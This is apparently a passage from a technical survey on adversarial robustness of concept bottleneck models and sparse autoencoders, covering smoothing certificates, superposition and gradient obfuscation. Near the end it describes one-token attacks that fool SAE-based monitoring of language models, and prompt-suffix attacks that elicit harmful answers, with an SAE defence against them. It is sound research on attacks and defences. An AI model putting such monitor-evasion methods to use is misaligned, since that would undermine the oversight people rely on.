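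On CUB, the ordinary network was the most accurate model without an attack and at attack limits between 0.0005 and 0.001. At higher limits, the sequential CBM was the most accurate. At 0.005, it was 10.7 points more accurate than the ordinary network and 9.0 points more accurate than the joint CBM. These attacks are weak. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.005 is little more than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, and Sinha and colleagues allowed changes forty times as large on birds.

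On ConceptMNIST, the sequential model led the ordinary network by 3.7 points once the limit passed 0.1. This result is weaker evidence about concepts, because ten of the dataset's concepts identify the digit, which is also the class. The first stage of the CBM therefore already classifies the digit, leaving almost nothing for the head to compute.

Adversarial training removed the advantage. When Rasheed and colleagues trained all three models on attacked images, the ordinary network beat both CBMs on CUB by about 9 points. It was also more robust to attack strengths not used in training and to two other kinds of attack. On digits it was slightly more robust to PGD, but results for the other attacks were mixed. Rasheed and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network adapts more easily because its units don't have to match a fixed list of concepts. Someone concerned about attacks would probably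 use adversarial training, so these results matter more in practice than those from models trained without it.

### Why filtering does not guarantee robustness

Rasheed and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. They define a model's vulnerability as the length of the gradient of its output with respect to its input. For a CBM with concept predictor $g$ and head $h$, the chain rule makes this gradient a product of one factor from $g$ and one from $h$. They argue that this product must be smaller than the gradient of an ordinary network because $g$ discards irrelevant variation.

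The chain rule doesn't imply that a concept bottleneck makes class predictions more robust. The ordinary network used for comparison has the same two parts, so its gradient is also a product of two factors, and which network has the smaller product depends on the weights each learns in training. A second argument relies on the information that the concepts filter out, measured as $H(Y\mid X,C)-H(Y\mid X)$, where $H$ is uncertainty, $X$ the image, $C$ the concept values and $Y$ the class. But the model computes $C$ from $X$, so $C$ adds no information once $X$ is known, and the difference is always zero.

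*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021) provides direct evidence against the general idea that discarding information protects a model. It examines networks trained to keep as little information about the input as they can while still predicting the class. Earlier studies had found these networks more robust than adversarially trained ones, but the paper finds that their defense is weak under a wider range of attacks. It attributes the earlier results to gradient obfuscation, in which a model's gradients are flat or misleading, so an attack that follows them misses damaging changes that exist.

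This kind of error is common. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), a stronger set of attacks called AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of 48 out of 49 published defences, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. Rasheed and colleagues used only PGD to measure the lead they found for CBMs without adversarial training. That lead may be real, but PGD may also have worked less well on the sequential model than on the others. An attack that uses no gradients would help settle this.

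Making a layer narrower does not seem to help either. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes image classifiers with a bottleneck of varying width. As the bottleneck shrank to a fifth of its full width, accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, in step with accuracy on clean images. Accuracy under attack was low at every width. The bottleneck units had no concept labels, so these results show only the effect of compression.

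### How the second stage changes the result

The way a model combines its concepts can matter as much to robustness as whether it uses concepts at all. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025) compares an ordinary CBM with models that replace the head with a table of probabilities. The concepts are attributes with several possible values, such as colour and shape. For a no-entry sign, the first stage should predict red, circle and slash. The second stage multiplies the probability of each combination of attribute values by the probability of each class given that combination, then adds up the results for each class.

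A second stage that computes class probabilities from attribute probabilities limits the damage from an attack. Chen and Zhao prove that the class probabilities cannot shift by more than the probabilities of the attribute combinations do, provided that the attributes are independent given the image. A linear head lacks this guarantee, because a large weight can turn a small shift in one concept into a large shift in a class score. In their tests, when an attacker altered the image to make the model mispredict one attribute, the probability-based model generally kept more of its accuracy than the ordinary CBM. Chen and Zhao's conclusion that the second stage has no effect on robustness is too strong, because their theorem gives only an upper limit and two second stages could fall below it by different amounts.

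Their improved version corrects errors. Suppose that any two classes differ in at least five attributes. If an attacker falsifies two of them, the reported attributes differ from those of the right class in two places and from those of every other class in at least three, so the model can still identify the right class. In general, it can correct up to $\lfloor (d-1)/2\rfloor$ false attributes, where $d$ is the smallest number of attributes in which any two classes differ. In a test where the model had to add up five handwritten digits from their images, this version stayed above 80% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.11, while the version without error correction fell below 40%.

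A very small vocabulary limits error correction, because $d$ can't exceed the number of attributes. A model needs at least three attributes to correct one error and at least five to correct two. But adding attributes also gives an attacker more to shift, and it weakens the theorem's upper bound, which sums the shifts in all the attributes.

Chen and Zhao had to select their data so that classes differed in three to five attributes, but real classes may differ in only one. The correction also assumes that an attacker falsifies attributes separately. On road signs, an attack on one attribute also damaged the others, probably because the model had learned shortcuts. For example, every diamond-shaped sign in that dataset is white, so a model can use the shape to guess the colour. Adversarial training reduced this spread. None of these tests included a classifier without concepts, so a designer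 can use them to choose a head but not to decide whether to have a bottleneck.

### Testing both kinds of model on the same generated images

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues argued that earlier studies disagree because they measured different things. The same model may appear robust or fragile depending on whether an attack aims to change the concepts or the class, and on how it alters the image.

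Their method uses an image generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. They inserted a layer of named concepts into the middle of the generator, which let them alter a picture in two ways. Adding noise to the latent code changes the picture gradually, without targeting any particular feature. Switching a concept, such as wing colour, from present to absent makes the generator draw the bird without it. They then showed the same altered pictures to an ordinary classifier, ResNet-50, and to a post-hoc CBM, which adds a concept layer and a head to an already trained network. Both used the same underlying network.

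For CUB, the generator had 15 concepts. The tests included only pictures that the two classifiers had put in the same class, and counted how often each classifier's prediction changed.

| Predictions that changed on CUB | Ordinary classifier | CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Latent noise of 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Latent noise of 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| Latent noise of 0.8 | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| 1 concept switched | 42.7% | 45.0% |
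| 5 concepts switched | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| 10 concepts switched | 90.0% | 90.4% |

The CBM's predictions changed more often at all nine settings that Zhang and colleagues tried, but the gaps were small. With nine tests, there is a good chance that at least one difference will look significant by luck, so Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by nine, the next smallest by eight, and so on. After correction, only the difference at five switched concepts remained significant, with a p-value of 0.032. That value is probably too low, because the test treated five random samples of 200 pictures as independent even though they could overlap.

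The number of concepts that changed was a poor guide to how many of the CBM's predictions changed. Latent noise of 0.5 changed about three of the generator's concepts on average and altered 87.8% of the predictions, while switching five concepts altered only 80.1%. How far the CBM's own concept values moved was a better guide.

On RIVAL-10, whose ten classes, such as cars and dogs, are easy to tell apart, both models' predictions rarely changed. Switching ten of the 18 concepts changed about 6% of each model's predictions.

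### What randomised smoothing can prove

Tests with random changes do not measure robustness to a determined attacker, so Zhang and colleagues also computed certified radii with randomised smoothing. This method works for any classifier because it uses only the classifier's predictions.

The method adds random noise to a latent code 1,000 times, generates a picture each time, and lets the classifier vote on each picture. The class with the most votes becomes the prediction. If the winner has a probability of $p_A$ under the noise and the runner-up has $p_B$, no change to the latent code shorter than

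$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the outcome. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With noise of 0.1 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.128.

The guarantee holds because an attacker who moves the latent code also moves the centre of the noise. If the move is short compared with $\sigma$, most of the noisy codes that were likely before remain likely, so the votes can change by only a limited amount. Because a thousand votes give only an estimate of the class probabilities, the method uses a lower bound for the winner and an upper bound for the runner-up, and gives no answer if the two are too close. The result holds with 95% confidence and applies to the voting version of the model, not to the original.

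Noise on concepts flips each one at random with probability $\rho$. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.1 and "cardinal" wins 95% of the votes. About 90% of the noisy pictures keep the red breast and 10% lose it. In the worst case, every lost vote comes from pictures without a red breast, so "cardinal" wins all the votes in the first group and half in the second. If an attacker switches the red breast off, only 10% of the noisy pictures have it and 90% don't. "Cardinal" still gets at least 10% plus half of 90%, which is 55%, so it wins. If it had started with 94% of the votes, the same calculation would give 46%, which is too low to guarantee a majority.

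On CUB, the ordinary classifier mostly had better certificates for latent noise than the CBM. At $\sigma=0.1$, its average certified radius was 0.103, compared with 0.092 for the CBM, and its voting version agreed with the original prediction on 81.7% of pictures, compared with 77.2% for the CBM. For concept switches at $\rho=0.1$, the average radius was 0.002 for the ordinary classifier and 0.001 for the CBM, so almost no picture had a guarantee against even a single switch.

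On RIVAL-10, the method could barely distinguish the models. The largest radius it can certify for latent noise is about $2.5\sigma$, when all 1,000 votes go to one of the ten classes, and both models came close to that at every noise level. Their true robustness could differ a good deal more than these results show.

### Results under attack

Zhang and colleagues attacked both models with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and is part of AutoAttack. They made small changes to either the latent code or the generator's concept values.

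| Accuracy on CUB under attack | Ordinary classifier | CBM | Ordinary, with smoothing | CBM, with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code, limit 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% | 33.5% | 47.0% |
| Latent code, limit 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% | 16.5% | 33.5% |
| Concepts, limit 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% | 80.5% | 71.0% |
| Concepts, limit 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% | 58.5% | 55.5% |

The CBM was more robust to attacks on the latent code but less robust to attacks on the concepts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck filters out some changes to the image but also gives attackers a new way to attack the model, and that this explains why earlier studies conflict.

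The first half of that conclusion needs more support. The CBM changed its predictions more often than the ordinary classifier under random latent noise, and had smaller certified radii at every noise level on CUB. The same model could still be much harder to attack in the same space, since the worst direction may differ from a typical one, but that would be odd. The CBM's gradients may also have been harder for the attack to follow. Zhang and colleagues present this experiment as a stress test rather than a direct comparison, and they report no significance tests for it.

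The second half has a different problem, which is that the attacker changes concepts inside the generator, not in the CBM's own bottleneck. The generator then produces a new image, which both classifiers receive in the usual way. The experiment therefore does not test the danger critics have in mind, where an attacker edits concept values through the controls meant for experts. A simpler explanation is that the CBM relies more on the visual features that the generator's concepts control. Changing those features may also change the right answer. A cardinal shown without its crest and with a different breast colour may no longer be a cardinal, so a classifier that changes its prediction could be correct.

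The results also vary with the underlying network. Zhang and colleagues added ten classes to RIVAL-10 that resembled the original ones, and found that latent noise of 0.5 changed 7.4% of the CBM's predictions and 9.9% of the ordinary classifier's. When they used DenseNet-161 as the underlying network instead, the noise changed more of the CBM's predictions (12.2%) than the ordinary classifier's (9.1%). They suggest that bottlenecks are most useful when classes are similar, but the DenseNet-161 results give little support for this.

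Zhang and colleagues' broader point still holds. Sinha and colleagues showed that an attacker can falsify concepts without changing the predicted class, and Rasheed and colleagues measured only the class, so both findings can be true of one model. But Zhang and colleagues have not shown why a CBM would do better under PGD on real photographs, because they did not attack pixels and neither of the earlier studies used a generator.

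### Changing the number of concepts

Zhang and colleagues ran the closest available experiment on vocabulary size. They started with RIVAL-10's 18 human-labelled concepts, had a language model propose 18 more, and compared versions with 18, 27 and 36 concepts on the same classes. Latent noise changed at most 0.06% of predictions in any version, so only the concept switches are informative.

| RIVAL-10 | 18 concepts | 27 concepts | 36 concepts |
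|---|---|---|---|
| Changed by 10 switches, ordinary classifier | 5.79% | 9.42% | 2.65% |
| Changed by 10 switches, CBM | 5.74% | 9.29% | 3.11% |
| Certified switches at $\rho=0.2$, ordinary classifier | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.15 |
| Certified switches at $\rho=0.2$, CBM | 3.08 | 2.01 | 2.20 |

The CBM with 36 concepts appears three times as stable as the one with 27, but the difference must come largely from the generated images, because the ordinary classifier, which has no concepts, improved even more. The generator's concept layer changed along with the vocabulary. Switching ten concepts affects 56% of them when there are 18 but only 28% when there are 36, and the added concepts may have less effect on the images.

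The gap between the two classifiers is a fairer measure. The CBM was ahead by 0.05 points with 18 concepts and by 0.13 with 27, but behind by 0.46 with 36. The first two gaps are far smaller than the variation between samples, which was at least half a point for each model. The third is larger than the variation in that version, which was about 0.2 points, so it may be real. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of the extra concepts overlap or matter unevenly, and that switching them destabilises the CBM. With fewer switches, the two classifiers performed almost identically in all three versions.

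This result is weak evidence that a large concept vocabulary can make a CBM less stable. It has little bearing on weight sparsity, because the test did not vary the number of non-zero weights per class. The test used generated images, random switches and post-hoc CBMs, whose underlying network never learns from the concept labels. The longer lists also included concepts proposed by a machine instead of labelled by people, so concept quality changed along with the number of concepts.

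Rasheed and colleagues had run a similar test with real attacks on images of handwritten digits. They started with the concept that names the digit and added others, such as closed loops and intersecting lines, one at a time. Accuracy without an attack hardly changed. Under attack, the joint CBM was about as weak as the ordinary network until it had four added concepts. It then overtook the sequential model, and its accuracy rose and fell as they added more. The sequential model's accuracy also fluctuated. They conclude that which concepts are added matters more than how many. The results fit that conclusion, but variation between training runs could produce the same pattern.

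### Keeping the concepts that move least

*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, a November 2026 study of damaged images, provides a cleaner test of that idea. It found that corruption reorders a model's top concepts, and it also measured how much each concept's value changes when an image is corrupted by noise, blur, fog or missing pixels. Most concepts changed little, but a minority changed several times as much. The study then removed the least stable concepts, retrained the head on clean images, and compared the resulting model with one missing the same number of randomly chosen concepts.

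| Accuracy on corrupted images | Concepts kept | All concepts | Change, most stable kept | Change, random set kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, DCBM | 1,200 of 2,048 | 45.1% | +1.3 | −1.3 |
| ImageNet, label-free CBM | 3,600 of 4,589 | 53.2% | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| ImageNet, post-hoc CBM | 3,600 of 4,589 | 49.7% | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| CUB, DCBM | 256 of 1,024 | 35.1% | +9.5 | −1.7 |
| CUB, label-free CBM | 206 of 329 | 39.7% | +3.2 | −1.2 |
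| CUB, post-hoc CBM | 84 of 112 | 50.8% | +1.8 | −2.1 |

Removing unstable concepts from the vocabulary made all six models more robust to corruption and usually lowered accuracy on clean images by half a point or less. All six became slightly less robust when concepts were removed at random. A smaller vocabulary is therefore not more robust in itself, at least against corruption, but a designer who chooses the concepts well can shrink the vocabulary and still make the model more robust.

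In the same study, the concept bottlenecks did not make class predictions more robust to image corruption. An ordinary linear classifier on the same CLIP features reached 56.7% accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images and 59.1% on corrupted bird images, higher than every CBM in the table. On ImageNet, this lead mostly reflects the classifier's higher accuracy on clean images, since corruption lowered its accuracy by 23 points and the CBMs' by 22 to 25. On birds, corruption lowered the classifier's accuracy by 22 points and the CBMs' by 27 to 41.

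*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports a similar effect when the background is misleading. The task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in the training images waterbirds tended to appear over water. Shortening a linear CBM's vocabulary to only the concepts that describe the bird and retraining it raised accuracy by about 13 points on each of the two groups where bird and background did not match. Shortening the vocabulary to only the background concepts instead lowered accuracy on those groups by 11 and 8 points.

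Corruption and misleading backgrounds differ from attacks, which target the concepts that are both easy to move and important to the class. Noise moves every concept without regard to the head's weights, so a model can cope with corruption and still fail under attack, as in the experiment with unnamed bottlenecks. A designer could nevertheless try the same selection method against attacks by removing the concepts that an attacker can push furthest.

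### The experiment nobody has published

No published study appears to set NEC or NCC to several values in the same model and measure how often attacks succeed. Srivastava et al. and De Santis et al. varied these counts but measured accuracy only on unaltered images. The studies that used attacks varied the vocabulary, the type of head or the training method instead.

The experiment would not take much work, because GLM-SAGA already produces a series of heads of varying sparsity for one fixed concept predictor. A researcher could perturb the pixels to attack each head, using several strong attacks and at least one that needs no gradients, and record the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. Sparser heads tend to be less accurate, so the comparison should include only images that all the heads classify correctly. It should also report the margins, to distinguish a head that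 is hard to attack from one that is merely confident. If the three-head example in the previous section is a good guide, robustness would first rise and then fall as the heads became sparser.

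## When few units are active at once: sparse dictionaries under attack

With activation sparsity, the image determines which units are non-zero. An attacker who alters the image can therefore change which concepts contribute to the decision, as well as how strongly they are activated.

### Why some bottlenecks take their units from a sparse autoencoder

*Concepts from Representations* (2026) takes its concepts from an SAE because a list written in advance may not suit the images or the network. It trains the SAE on CLIP's image vectors, selects the images with the highest values for each unit, and has a multimodal language model summarise what those images share.

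An SAE's features still need to be checked for interpretability. *Position* (2025) defines a concept as a quality that an input may or may not have, and calls a feature interpretable only if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Nothing in an SAE's training makes its features meet this definition. In M-CBM, De Santis and colleagues trained a new predictor for each named concept instead of relying on the SAE's own units.

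*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines named units with 36 "free" units. The named units learn from labels for whether a concept is present and where it is in the image. The free units then learn whatever the named ones miss, under an L1 penalty. On photographs of faces, where all the named concepts were facial, the named units' reconstruction error was about 1.4 times as large outside the face as inside it. The ratio was about 1 for an earlier design without location labels, so these labels apparently help keep unrelated information out of the named units. However, if a classifier also used the free units, the named concepts alone would not fully explain its decisions.

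### How a near-tie changes the explanation

An SAE first computes a raw value for each unit that measures how well the network's activations match that unit's direction. In an SAE with an L1 penalty, a unit fires if its raw value is above zero. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) describes the penalty as making units compete. This competition happens mainly during training. Under a top-k rule, units also compete for the $k$ places on every new image.

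Suppose that $k$ is 2 and the dictionary has four units, again with invented numbers.

| | Red breast | Crested head | Hooked beak | Black wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw value, original photograph | 4.00 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Value after the top-2 rule | 4.00 | 2.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Raw value, altered photograph | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.01 | 0.50 |
| Value after the top-2 rule | 4.00 | 0 | 2.01 | 0 |

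The raw values have moved by a Euclidean distance of 0.014, but the values that reach the head have moved by 2.84, about 200 times as far. The explanation has changed from "red breast, crested head" to "red breast, hooked beak", although the photograph is almost the same.

The effect on the class depends on the head. If the head gives the crest and the beak the same weights, the class scores stay the same and only the explanation is wrong. If each unit of crest adds 1 to the cardinal's lead over a rival and each unit of beak subtracts 1, the lead falls by 4.02.

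An SAE with an L1 penalty has no such jump, because a unit's value rises continuously from zero as the unit becomes active. If its biases lowered all four raw values by 1.9, the crest would go from 0.11 to 0.10 and the beak from 0.10 to 0.11. A list of the top two concepts would still change, but anyone who looked at the values would see that the two were nearly tied. The fixed threshold that replaces the ranking in batch top-k does cause a jump. With a threshold of 2.005, a unit that slips from 2.01 to 2.00 drops to 0.

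The top-k selection cannot change if the gap between the last unit selected and the first one left out is more than twice the largest change the attacker can make to any raw value. The factor of 2 arises for the same reason as in the sparsifying front end of Marzi and colleagues. In the example the gap is 0.01, so moving each value 0.005 toward the other produces a tie. A designer could report this gap next to the explanation to warn readers when another concept was nearly selected.

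Top-k selection also rules out Sridhar's lower bound on the change to the image, which requires a limit on how fast the concept values can change as the image changes. Under top-k selection those values can jump, so a large certified radius in concept space guarantees nothing about the image.

### Changing one word in a language model

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how fragile trained SAEs are in language models, where researchers hope to monitor a model by watching which SAE units fire. The attacker may replace or add one token (a word or part of a word) in a text that is typically 5 to 30 tokens long. They studied four scenarios, which differ in whether the attacker wants to imitate a second, unrelated text and in how many units the attacker wants to change.

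| | Many units at once | One chosen unit |
|---|---|---|
| No second text | Make the active units as different as possible from the original ones | Switch off a very active unit, or switch on a very inactive one |
| Unrelated second text | Make the active units resemble those of the second text | Switch on a unit that only the second text activates, or switch off one that only the original activates |

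For attacks on many units, they measured overlap, the share of the $k$ most active units that two texts have in common, where $k$ is the number of units the second text activates. If $k$ is 50 and the texts share 15 of their top 50 units, the overlap is 30%. For attacks on one unit, they counted how often that unit switched.

Their main results are for Gemma2-9B, an open language model, with a dictionary of about 131,000 units. Changing one token nearly doubled the overlap with an unrelated text. When the aim was only to disrupt the explanation, it cut the overlap with the original text to 20–30%. Attacks on single units generally succeeded for more than 60% of the chosen units, and for about 90% when the goal was to switch one off. They consistently failed only at switching on the units with the lowest values, which Li and colleagues attribute to "dead" units that no input activates. These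 figures average over every position in the text, so an attacker who could choose the best position would presumably do better.

The attack might have changed the language model's own activations just as much, in which case the SAE's output would reflect a real difference. To test this, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on those activations to detect one broad property per dataset, such as whether a headline was about business. The classifiers missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often on the altered texts than on the originals. Li and colleagues conclude that the attacks leave the model's internal representation largely unchanged. They are probably right about the broad topic, but finer details could still have changed, and replacing one word in ten can alter a text's meaning.

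A second test is more convincing on this point because it had no attacker. A language model produced 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The average overlap between the most active units and those of the original was 66% to 73%, depending on the model and dictionary, so around 30% of these units changed although the meaning hardly did. None of the individually chosen units switched. In both Gemma models, overlap was 2 to 3 points lower with the larger dictionary, which is slight evidence that a larger dictionary makes the set of most active units less stable.

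Li and colleagues conclude that SAE explanations are fragile and may be unsuitable for monitoring and oversight unless the noise in them can be removed. They suggest using their attacks to identify and filter out unreliable units. The attack resembles the one Sinha and colleagues used on CBMs, since it changes the explanation but leaves the underlying model mostly unaffected. An attacker who can adjust thousands of pixels by tiny amounts has finer control than one who must replace a whole token, so SAE bottlenecks for images could be at least as fragile as those for text.

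### Noise on units that should be zero

In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) applied randomised smoothing to the SAE units of an ImageNet classifier. They added noise to the unit values, so their certificates concern concept space. Ordinary smoothing adds the same amount of noise to every unit. Their method instead finds the 500 images most similar to the input and adds noise along the directions in which those images differ, in proportion to the differences.

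Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed model classifies correctly and with a guarantee.

| Noise level | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise on every unit | 67.1% | 64.0% | 45.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise shaped by similar images | 68.1% | 68.1% | 68.6% | 63.8% | 47.2% |

Equal noise does so much damage because almost all of it is added to units that should be zero. If 40 of 8,000 units are active, 99.5% of the units that receive noise are inactive. In an example from Niazi and colleagues, equal noise switched on weak or absent concepts, while the shaped noise mostly preserved the original ones.

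The comparison favors the shaped noise, because the same noise level produces changes of very different sizes. In one example at a level of 1.00, equal noise moved the unit values by a distance of 90.27 and shaped noise by only 5.15. Niazi and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that the choice of directions still seemed to matter when they matched the sizes. Their certificate, however, covers only changes that resemble the differences between real images. An attacker who can edit unit values may switch on a concept that no similar image contains, so the results for equal noise are more relevant to that attack. Niazi and colleagues also did not test a dense concept layer of the same size, so the results may depend as much on the number of units as on their sparsity.

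### More features than dimensions

SAEs have large dictionaries because networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. A layer with 512 units can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents 5,000 features, many of their directions must overlap, and activating one feature slightly changes the readings of others. This interference is usually small because few features occur in the same input, but an attacker can increase it by activating many features together.

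Suppose one feature overlaps with 30 others, by 0.1 each. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.05 changes the first feature's reading by 0.05 directly and by another 0.15 through the overlaps, four times the change possible without superposition. If the attacker must instead limit the Euclidean length of the change, the advantage is only 14%, because the combined effect grows with $\sqrt{1+30\times0.1^2}=1.14$. Larger or more numerous overlaps increase both figures.

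*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed in a small artificial network. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended this experiment. Their network squeezes 100 features $x$ into 20 numbers and then tries to rebuild them:

$$x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x+b),$$

where $W$ is a 20-by-100 matrix and ReLU sets negative values to zero. They measured superposition as features per dimension. Each feature that the network represents has a column in $W$ of length about 1, so adding up the squared weights and dividing by 20 gives a good estimate.

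To vary superposition, they trained 30 networks on data in which each feature appeared in between 10% and 100% of inputs. By sparsity they mean how rarely features occur in the data. This differs from a small vocabulary, weight sparsity or activation sparsity in a bottleneck, although rare features do lead to few active ones per input. Rare features seldom interfere with one another, so the network can represent more of them.

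When Gorton and Lewis repeated the attack from 2022, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. Their main experiments used a stronger attack, and vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip when the features formed opposite pairs. So vulnerability depends on how the features are arranged as well as on the amount of superposition.

Besides the image classifiers with narrow bottlenecks discussed in the previous section, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) describes an artificial task in which each input contains evidence for several classes and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The right answer can therefore be recomputed after an attack. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example,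 because any change that altered the prediction also altered the right answer. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded and closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps.

They conclude that superposition can create vulnerability but is not necessary for it, since real networks may have other weaknesses that are easier to exploit. In their setting, the overlapping features are the head's rows of weights for different classes. A CBM with 112 concepts and 200 bird species has the same constraint, because 200 rows of 112 weights cannot all be at right angles to one another. This gives some reason to suspect that a vocabulary much smaller than the number of classes helps an attacker, but they did not test this with named concepts.

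### Attacked images activate more units

If attacks exploit interference, they should activate features unrelated to the image. Gorton and Lewis tested this by training SAEs on ResNet-18 and counting active units for 100,000 images before and after two kinds of attack. The first version of their paper had a plotting error that exaggerated the difference. These are the averages in the corrected version of September 2025.

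| Part of the network | Clean images | One-step attack | Multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

The multi-step attack increased the number of active units throughout the network, by 12% in the first layer and 179% in the last stage. The one-step attack had its largest effect in the early layers and almost none by the last stage. The interference explanation predicts more active units, but the increase does not prove it, since an unusual image might activate more units for other reasons.

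The number of active units at the last stage looks like a good way to detect attacks. The reported standard errors imply that this count typically varies by about 21 between clean images and about 36 between attacked ones, so a cut-off near 215 would separate the two groups almost perfectly. However, it would miss the one-step attack, and an attacker who expected this check could look for a change that keeps the count low. The check wouldn't work for a top-k SAE, because its count is fixed. There, the extra units could instead displace genuine ones from the top k.

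### Why adversarial training can reduce superposition

Gorton and Lewis also trained their small networks on attacked inputs and found that this reduced superposition. They could not measure superposition directly in ResNet-18. However, with the same number of active units, SAEs reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately than those of normally trained ones, which suggests less interference.

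Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, argues that adversarial training makes a network give up features that an attacker can easily disturb, so it has fewer to fit into its dimensions. He used the same design, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, but multiplied 30 features by 6 to make them strong and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. After adversarial training, the network had dropped all 70 weak features and kept the 30 strong ones at each of the sparsity levels he tested, which were 0.78, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90. (At 0.90, each feature is absent from 90% of inputs.) After ordinary training, it had dropped no features at the two highest levels.

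The design of the experiment makes this outcome likely. At a sparsity of 0.90, an input has about three strong features with values near 5.7, so its length is roughly 10. The attack may change the input by a tenth of the average length, or about 1, which is five times the largest value a weak feature can have. A network can hardly reconstruct a weak feature under attack, and leaving it out adds little error, because the squared error from a missing weak feature is only 1/900 of that from a missing strong one.

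Elimadi also chose the sparsity range because adversarial training consistently removed more features there. He left out levels of 0.7 and below, where both kinds of training drop most features, and levels of 0.98 and above, where both keep them all. The experiment shows one way adversarial training can reduce superposition, but not how often this happens in real networks.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can also have the opposite effect. They trained an SAE on a network's activations, calculated each unit's share $p_i$ of the total activity, and defined the number of effective features as

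$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big).$$

Four equally active units give an $F$ of 4. If one unit accounts for 97% of the activity and the others for 1% each, $F$ is 1.18. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition.

Adversarial training as much as doubled the number of effective features on two-class tasks but reduced it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wider networks were more likely to gain features, and in the later layers of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 the number rose as much as fourfold. A robust network therefore need not have few features. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features as a defence, while one without it has to drop some. Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18 had to separate ImageNet's thousand classes, so it may have had no spare capacity. The two studies also used different indirect measures.

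### Defences that hid their gradients

Researchers have also used the top-k rule to defend image classifiers. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) applied it to whole layers in place of the usual activation function. They wanted the layer's output to jump when the set of active units changes, because these jumps make the network's gradient useless to an attacker. Their networks were more robust than ordinary ones in every test they ran with attackers who knew all the weights.

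*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) explains why such tests can mislead. A small change to the input switches many units on or off, so the predictions jump. The gradient describes only what happens while the same units stay active, so it can't be used to predict the next jump.

Suppose an attacker moves an image gradually in one direction. After every 0.001 of movement, the active units change and the margin drops by 0.0105, and between these drops it rises by 0.0005. Over a distance of 0.1, the margin falls by 1, which may be enough to change the class. But wherever the gradient exists, it indicates a rise of 0.5 per unit of distance, so an attack that follows the gradient moves the image the opposite way. This is an example of the gradient obfuscation described in the previous section. Comparing the margin at points 0.02 apart would reveal the overall fall of 10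 per unit of distance.

According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), later attackers used this kind of averaging to estimate the gradient better, and ran PGD for 400 steps, more than in the original tests. This was enough to show that the defence was vulnerable. Xiao and colleagues had also tried attacks built on a different network, which need no gradients from the defended one, but *Beware the Black-Box* describes these as weak and not adapted to the defence.

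Stochastic activation pruning drops units at random but is more likely to keep strongly active ones. This hides the gradient from an attacker by making it differ each time the model runs. The attacker can adapt by averaging the gradient over many runs.

A bottleneck made of top-k SAE units has the same weakness as k-winners-take-all. In the near-tie example, the value of "hooked beak" after selection is 0, and a small enough change to its raw value leaves it at 0, so its gradient is zero. An attack that followed only the gradients of the selected values would not detect that raising the raw value by 0.01 would get the unit selected. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by guiding their search with the raw values and then checking which units fired. Anyone who tests a top-k bottleneck should do something similar, or the model may look more robust than it is.

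### An SAE as a defence for a language model

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, report that replacing the activations at one layer of a language model with an SAE's reconstruction makes the model harder to attack. They tested attacks that add text to a prompt to obtain a harmful answer. Across six models, the median success rate fell from 55% to 19% for a gradient-based attack and from 19% to 10% for one that does not use gradients.

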